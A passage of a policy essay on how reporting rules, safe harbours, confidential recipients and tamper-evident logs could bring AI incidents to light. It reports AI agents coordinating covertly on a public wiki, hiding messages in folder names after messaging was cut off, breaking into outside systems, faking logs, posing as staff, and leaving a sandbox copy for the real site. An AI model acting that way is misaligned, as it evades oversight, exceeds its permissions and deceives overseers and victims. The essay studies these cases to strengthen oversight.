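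McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but an outsider who later read the requirement "agents must not write to external sites" wouldn't necessarily learn that thousands of agents had already done so.

The databases can also get known incidents wrong. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news stories, and it has at least three entries on DseWiki. The activity there began in 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the activity with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone counting entries by year could therefore count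 one event several times and put it in years when it didn't happen. The monitor labels these summaries as AI-generated, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries is unlikely to check each one.

### Incidents that leave no outside trace

Some incidents never affect anything outside the developer's computers. Fortune (2026) reported that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they had been leaving each other messages on the company's own systems. After OpenAI removed their ability to post messages in early July, the agents created folders and used the folder names as messages. No victim or volunteer could have found those folders. The public knows about them because OpenAI's executives described them at a conference.

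Such incidents can come to light later only if somebody keeps the records. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, neither Anthropic nor METR could have found the intrusion that way, and the transcripts of the April intrusion might have been deleted too. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed, the same fault switched off the logging, so some of what happened may be impossible to reconstruct.

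GovAI recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve. China already requires providers of deepfake services to keep records when they remove illegal or harmful content, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve evidence about Hugging Face could do so only because they knew about the breach. A standing duty to preserve data would also protect evidence of incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

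Requiring companies to keep logs would partly avoid the problem McGregor describes, because computers generate logs automatically and no employee has to write a damaging account. Lawyers could still demand the logs in a lawsuit, so companies would have a reason to oppose the requirement. Keeping conversations for years would also threaten customers' privacy. That objection is weaker for tests like those in which Anthropic's intrusions happened, because the transcripts don't record customers' conversations.

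### Is discovery becoming more likely?

The table gives a rough judgement for incidents like those of 2026.

| Kind of incident | Who outside the company could notice it | Is discovery becoming more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents post on public websites | Anyone who searches | Yes, considerably |
| Agents break into another organisation | The victim, if it monitors its systems | Yes, for well-equipped victims |
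| Agents submit false information | The recipient, if it checks | Perhaps slightly |
| Agents misbehave on the developer's own servers | Nobody, unless an employee talks | Somewhat, through leaks |
| A safeguard fails and nobody exploits it | Almost nobody | Probably not |

Outsiders have quickly become better at finding incidents on public websites. They took about three months to recognise the messages on DseWiki, but volunteers found more sites within hours of the first report. They now have examples to compare against and AI tools that make searching easy. By October, an executive could no longer reasonably have expected the messages to stay unnoticed, as they might have in August.

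Public attention may also have encouraged developers to disclose more. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites, according to Lau and colleagues. Some of these incidents might have become public anyway.

This could change if volunteers lose interest or agents stop using such obvious names. Developers may also stop agents from posting on outside sites, which would prevent real harm but mean that a larger share of the remaining incidents happen on the developers' own servers. Discovering those incidents still depends mainly on whether an employee speaks up and whether the company has kept its logs.

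## Which reporting rules would bring the most AI incidents to light?

When only the developer knows about an incident, it will report it only if the rules make reporting cheap enough or silence risky enough. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold companies to account
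- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or people's rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether the law compels anyone to report
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

A reporting system's aim limits the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim say systems pursuing both aims are rare, because companies will hold back from volunteering their mistakes to a recipient that can fine them. They suggest each aim may need its own system.

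The main current proposal for frontier AI is GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara. It recommends that governments:

1. require developers to report near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events
4. require more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers
5. specify what data developers must preserve
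6. try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry

A safe harbour rule reduces or removes penalties for those who report honestly and on time. It is the only one of the seven rules aimed mainly at reducing what a company loses by reporting.

### Cheaper reports or riskier silence?

Disclosing the larger incident in the second section would have cost the company $20 million and brought a benefit of $5 million. Silence carried a 15% chance of exposure, which would have cost $80 million, so the company did not disclose the incident. The table shows what happens if confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting to $8 million, or if better outside detection doubles the chance of exposure. The numbers are illustrative, and the table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

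| Rule | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report, 15% chance of exposure | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | Stay silent |
| Confidential report, 15% chance | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | Report |
| Public report, 30% chance | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0.30 × 80 = 24 | Report |
| Confidential report, 30% chance | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.30 × 80 = 24 | Report |

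Either change is enough to make the company report in this example, but an incident that outsiders could hardly ever discover requires both. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss from silence is 1.6, which is less than the loss of 3 from a confidential report. Doubling the chance to 4% raises the expected loss from silence to 3.2, and the company then reports only if it can do so confidentially.

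The two changes also produce different kinds of report. A confidential report may never reach the public, whereas better detection leads companies to make announcements, as a case from October suggests. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into a database and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, but they identified it as a copy and twice returned to the real one.

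Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, yet both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. That fits the table, since silence is pointless when the chance of exposure is near 100%. But Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

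### How wide should the duty be?

Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report whatever is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report deception or loss of control, but the duty to report wouldn't depend on proving either.

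A company lawyer would struggle to apply a test based on what might change someone's understanding. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October contain a more usable definition. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker feeding the agent instructions. The incomplete visa applications and the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised on a company server would probably both qualify.

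A wide definition of an incident could produce more reports than the recipient can handle. Anthropic's later search for intrusions covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 recorded an agent overstepping its limits in some small way, Anthropic alone would file about 4,810 reports. The FDA has received reports about medical devices faster than analysts could read them.

Requiring reports only of "significant" incidents would exclude many of these cases, but it would let the developer decide which ones. It would be safer to require developers to report serious events individually and promptly, and to summarise minor ones periodically. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events, partly because it lets engineers deal with the problem first.

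#### Which companies, and at what stage?

Several proposals limit the duty to report in ways that would miss known incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal reporting duty like those in nuclear power and aviation, but only for systems already in use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before one of the two models involved had been released. GovAI's recommendation to cover training and testing would close this gap.

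The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply its reporting duty to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on LessWrong. Because this duty applies to the company, it would cover more than California's, which applies to individual models. Once a developer trains one model above the threshold, its smaller models could be covered too, depending on the bill's wording.

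In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to concentrating on frontier developers. They point out that in June researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm powered by AI models that anyone can download and run. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. Frontier developers would not necessarily know about such an attack or be able to report it.

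Rules that cover only developers can also miss incidents during outside testing. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by Trajectory Labs, an outside laboratory that trains no frontier models of its own. A rule could therefore require reports from whoever is running the agent as well as from the developer. Small firms would find a long form burdensome, but they could manage a one-page notice.

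### Should near misses be compulsory?

The October guidance defines a control near miss as an event that was not an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can send details to the agencies if they wish, but GovAI would make reporting compulsory.

Suppose an agent writes a script to copy private files to an outside server, and an engineer happens to see it and stops the run. A report could help every other developer that uses the same kind of agent. But a legal duty alone would give the company little more reason to report the incident, because only the engineer's team knows about it and the company faces almost no chance of a penalty for not reporting it.

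European aviation law requires people to report many near misses. But when two planes pass too close, two crews and a controller may all see it. They often work for different employers, and each knows that another may report it. At an AI developer, everyone who sees a near miss usually works for the same company.

A compulsory rule would probably work best for near misses that computers record automatically. A regulator could list them:

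- an agent reaches the internet from a test that should be closed
- an agent uses a password that nobody gave it
- a monitoring system or safety filter stops working for more than a day

California's new rules for self-driving cars apply the same idea by requiring reports of hard braking. Reporting could stay voluntary for near misses that take judgement to identify, such as an agent seeming to plan something harmful. Companies could still avoid reporting the listed events by not recording them, so the rule would also have to specify what companies must record.

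### Who should receive the reports?

NASA's success in getting pilots to report incidents is the best argument for sending reports to a body that cannot punish. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes have reason not to want reports, because a rising number of incidents can make a regulator look bad. A body that isn't responsible for preventing incidents has less reason to avoid reports of them.

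A single recipient can collect reports from several sources. Dixon and Frase's hybrid framework, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, combines compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

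This shows that a reporting system with many sources can catch nearly every incident, but few pilots would be embarrassed by a bird strike. For AI, extra channels matter most when the company has a reason to hide an incident. An engineer, a contractor and the owner of a damaged website could each report the same incident, and the developer would know this.

An American body that could play NASA's role may be hard to find. One candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Even with legal protections, a developer on bad terms with the White House might not trust such a body with its worst mistakes.

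Developers could also tell one another about incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes this information sharing from formal incident reporting. Sharing can be informal and continuous, on terms the parties agree on. That makes it useful for warning rivals about a shared technical flaw, but it is less likely to reveal an embarrassing failure because the developer still chooses what to share.

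A body that only receives reports can't make companies fix the problems they disclose. Southwest Airlines, for example, repeatedly disclosed violations to an office that didn't check whether it had corrected the causes. GovAI's recommendation to follow up on promised fixes therefore matters as much as confidentiality. The recipient could pass a case to the regulator if the company misses its own deadline for the fix.

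### Can a report hide which company it came from?

Anonymous reporting would hide an AI company less well than it hides a pilot, whom NASA can conceal among hundreds of thousands. Fischer and Presta name six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. A reader who knows only that one of the six had an incident has a one-in-six chance of guessing which.

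A few details in an incident report would often identify the developer, even if the report doesn't name it. For example, "A coding agent used by banks deleted a client's backups during an update in May" may describe only one product. Leaving out the banks, the update and the month would protect the developer but also omit much of what another engineer needs to know.

Yearly totals can reveal how many incidents a particular developer reported. Suppose only two developers file reports and the total for the year is five. A developer that filed two knows that its rival filed three. If the government groups the totals by type of incident, engineers at each developer may be able to work out what happened at the other.

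A company can still have reason to report when confidentiality is imperfect. In the table, a confidential report costs 8 if the company's name stays secret, and we can assume it costs the full 20 if people work out the name. If a hidden incident has a 15% chance of being exposed, the company does better to report as long as the chance that its name gets out is below 75%. But if confidentiality also removes the benefit of 5, because customers can't credit the company for candour they don't know about, the limit falls to 33%. With six likely suspects and a detailed report, the chance of being identified could easily be higher than 33%.

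Delaying publication of a report may protect a company better than removing its name. A year later, nobody may be using the model any more, and journalists may have moved on. But other developers can't wait a year to hear about a flaw in their own systems, so the report's recipient could warn them about it immediately and wait to publish who was hurt and how. Arnold and Llerena also suggest combining reports from several companies, which works better once there are enough reports.

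The public also has a claim to know which developer was involved. A small business choosing between two AI agents would reasonably want to know that one of them has deleted customers' files. If every report is anonymous, the reports can't help safer developers win customers from careless ones. Developers' names should therefore be published sooner when someone has been harmed, and later or never when a company voluntarily reports a near miss.

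Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in early August the White House showed companies its framework for overseeing powerful models but didn't let them photograph it. The version they saw had no process for public incident reporting.

### Does protecting candour protect the company too much?

As Hoefer warns, the details that make an incident report useful can also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The developer's lawyers will therefore want to make the report short and vague.

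American officials are trying to encourage candour and increase liability at the same time. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes how the administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability might have that effect, but it would also give companies more reason to hide the attacks they failed to prevent.

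The White House task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Emergent makes the stronger claim that the task force urged a year of reduced liability for companies that report. Operators of banks or power stations would usually be the victims of an attack, so giving them legal protection wouldn't necessarily help a developer whose agent carried out the attack.

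EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) notes that Reuters described only a discussion, with no new legal protection. The existing Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Even if Congress does, the law would probably do little to protect a developer that describes its own carelessness.

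#### Protecting the report but not the facts

A safe harbour could stop a company's incident report from being used against it in court while leaving the underlying evidence available. If an AI agent deleted a dentist's appointment records and the developer reported it, the dentist couldn't use the report in a lawsuit but could demand the agent's logs and question the engineers. Pilots have similar protection: the FAA can't use a pilot's report against the pilot but can still act on radar data.

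Without the report, the dentist might not learn which of ten thousand log files mattered. The developer's lawyers might also try to put every damaging document into the protected report, so the law would have to exclude from protection any records the company made for other purposes, such as ordinary emails between engineers.

Complete immunity would be much harder to justify. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone accessed a computer intentionally, so it mostly doesn't hold developers responsible when their agents break in unprompted. If Congress also granted immunity from private lawsuits, a company could avoid nearly all legal consequences by reporting the incident.

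A narrower safe harbour would waive regulatory fines only if the company reported on time, told the victims and fixed the cause. It would exclude deliberate or reckless conduct and repeated failures of the same kind. Victims could still claim compensation. This might not persuade a company that mainly fears being sued, but blocking those claims would leave victims uncompensated for the sake of better information about safety. GovAI's suggestion to begin with a pilot is sensible, because nobody yet knows how strongly AI developers would respond.

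### Who can check the developer's account?

An incident report depends on the company's honesty unless someone else can examine the evidence. Wei and Heim point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't regulate anyone. Companies take part in its investigations partly because they get access to information about what happened.

GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation of an AI incident. But the EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. They say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Other developers may conclude that they should write fuller reports, or avoid reporting when the law is unclear.

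The prospect of an independent investigation can make a company less willing to report an incident, because outsiders would examine its records. But an investigation can also uncover incidents nobody was looking for. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR. Rules could limit full investigations to events that caused serious harm or came close to it, so that companies wouldn't expect one after reporting a minor near miss.

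Investigators would also need the power to demand evidence. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event, so a fixed form can't cover them all. In the Hugging Face case, they wanted to know what instructions the agents had received, how strong the barriers were and whether earlier warnings existed, and OpenAI held that information.

#### Logs that nobody can quietly change

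A developer that controls all the logs can delete them, lose them or hand over only some. Cruise, for example, showed different audiences different versions of its crash video. The October guidance advises developers to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary.

A developer could make tampering with its logs detectable by depositing a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. Changing even one character in the logs would change the fingerprint. The outside body couldn't read the logs from the fingerprint, so trade secrets and customers' conversations would stay private. If investigators later asked for the logs for 14 May, they could check that nobody had altered them since that day.

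Fingerprints don't help if the original record is missing or false, as with the logs that agents faked in the Hugging Face attack. The most useful records therefore come from equipment the agent can't control, such as the network hardware that registers every outside connection. A developer could still leave a system out of its logging, so an auditor would occasionally need to check what the developer records.

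### What should the law punish?

Punishing a company for a late or false report, rather than for the incident itself, gives it a reason to disclose the incident instead of hiding it. In the example with a public report and a 15% chance of exposure, staying silent saves the company $3 million. The company would expect to pay only 15% of any fine for concealment, so the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that saving. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

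Large fines could also lead companies to investigate less, as happens in Dahm and colleagues' model. The law can reduce this temptation by requiring particular checks, such as a monthly search of test logs for unexpected outside connections, and penalising companies that skip them.

Deadlines also need careful wording, because a company can always delay a report by saying that it is still investigating. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three intrusions, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

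Arnold and Llerena propose letting a company send a simple notice first and a full report later. The notice could contain errors without penalty, provided the company corrected them. Each full report should also give the dates when the incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it first told anyone. Researchers could then measure slow detection separately from slow disclosure, which the records of late device reports allow only in part.

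A rule could also require every covered company to state each quarter how many reportable incidents it had found, even if there were none. If an executive had to sign a statement that there were none, hiding a known incident would require lying. Some executives would still lie, but Cruise's false report to NHTSA shows that prosecutors can use a false written statement as evidence.

### One incident under a combined design

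Suppose a developer is testing whether its agent can answer difficult history questions. On 2 March the agent guesses the password to a staff page on a museum's website, finds nothing useful and leaves without changing any files. The developer notices on 1 April, when a monthly search of its network logs flags the connection.

The table shows what would happen if the law combined a wide duty, a confidential recipient that can't punish, a narrow safe harbour and delayed publication. The deadlines are examples.

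| Date | What the developer or recipient does | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer's network equipment records the connection, and an outside body stores a fingerprint of the log | Nobody yet |
| 1 April | The monthly search flags the connection, and an engineer confirms it | The developer |
| By 4 April | The developer sends a short notice to the recipient and contacts a named person at the museum | The recipient and the museum |
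| By 1 May | The developer files a full report with the three dates and a plan to close the gap; the recipient warns other developers about the flaw | Other developers learn of the flaw but not the company's name |
| July | The developer includes the incident in its signed quarterly total; the recipient publishes a short description without the name | The public learns that such an incident happened |
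| The following April | The recipient confirms the fix and publishes the report, with the name if the museum has already made it public | The public learns the details |

The museum would learn a month after the intrusion that it needed a better password, and it should be free to tell a newspaper on 4 April. The developer could therefore never count on complete confidentiality and might prefer to announce the incident itself. The confidential channel would matter more if the agent had stayed on the developer's own servers, because there would then be no museum to notify.

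The developer would pay no regulatory fine, because it reported on time and the agent had done no damage. The museum could still claim the cost of checking its systems. The report's recipient wouldn't normally start a full investigation, but it might if three developers reported similar intrusions in the same month, since that would suggest a common flaw.

Suppose instead that the developer's managers decide on 1 April to say nothing. The engineer who confirmed the intrusion could report it to the same recipient, with legal protection against being fired. The museum might find a strange login and look up its address in a public list of the developer's servers. In July an executive would have to sign a total that omitted the incident. If an investigator asked for the March logs a year later, the developer would have to produce a file that matched the stored fingerprint or explain why it couldn't.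 Any of these checks could fail, but the incident would stay hidden only if all of them did.

Managers who preferred not to know could skip the monthly search, but skipping it would break the law even if no incident had occurred. They might more easily get away with a badly designed search. A search for only large data transfers would miss an agent that logged in, read one page and left. The developer could then truthfully report that it had run the search and found nothing, and the museum would keep its weak password.
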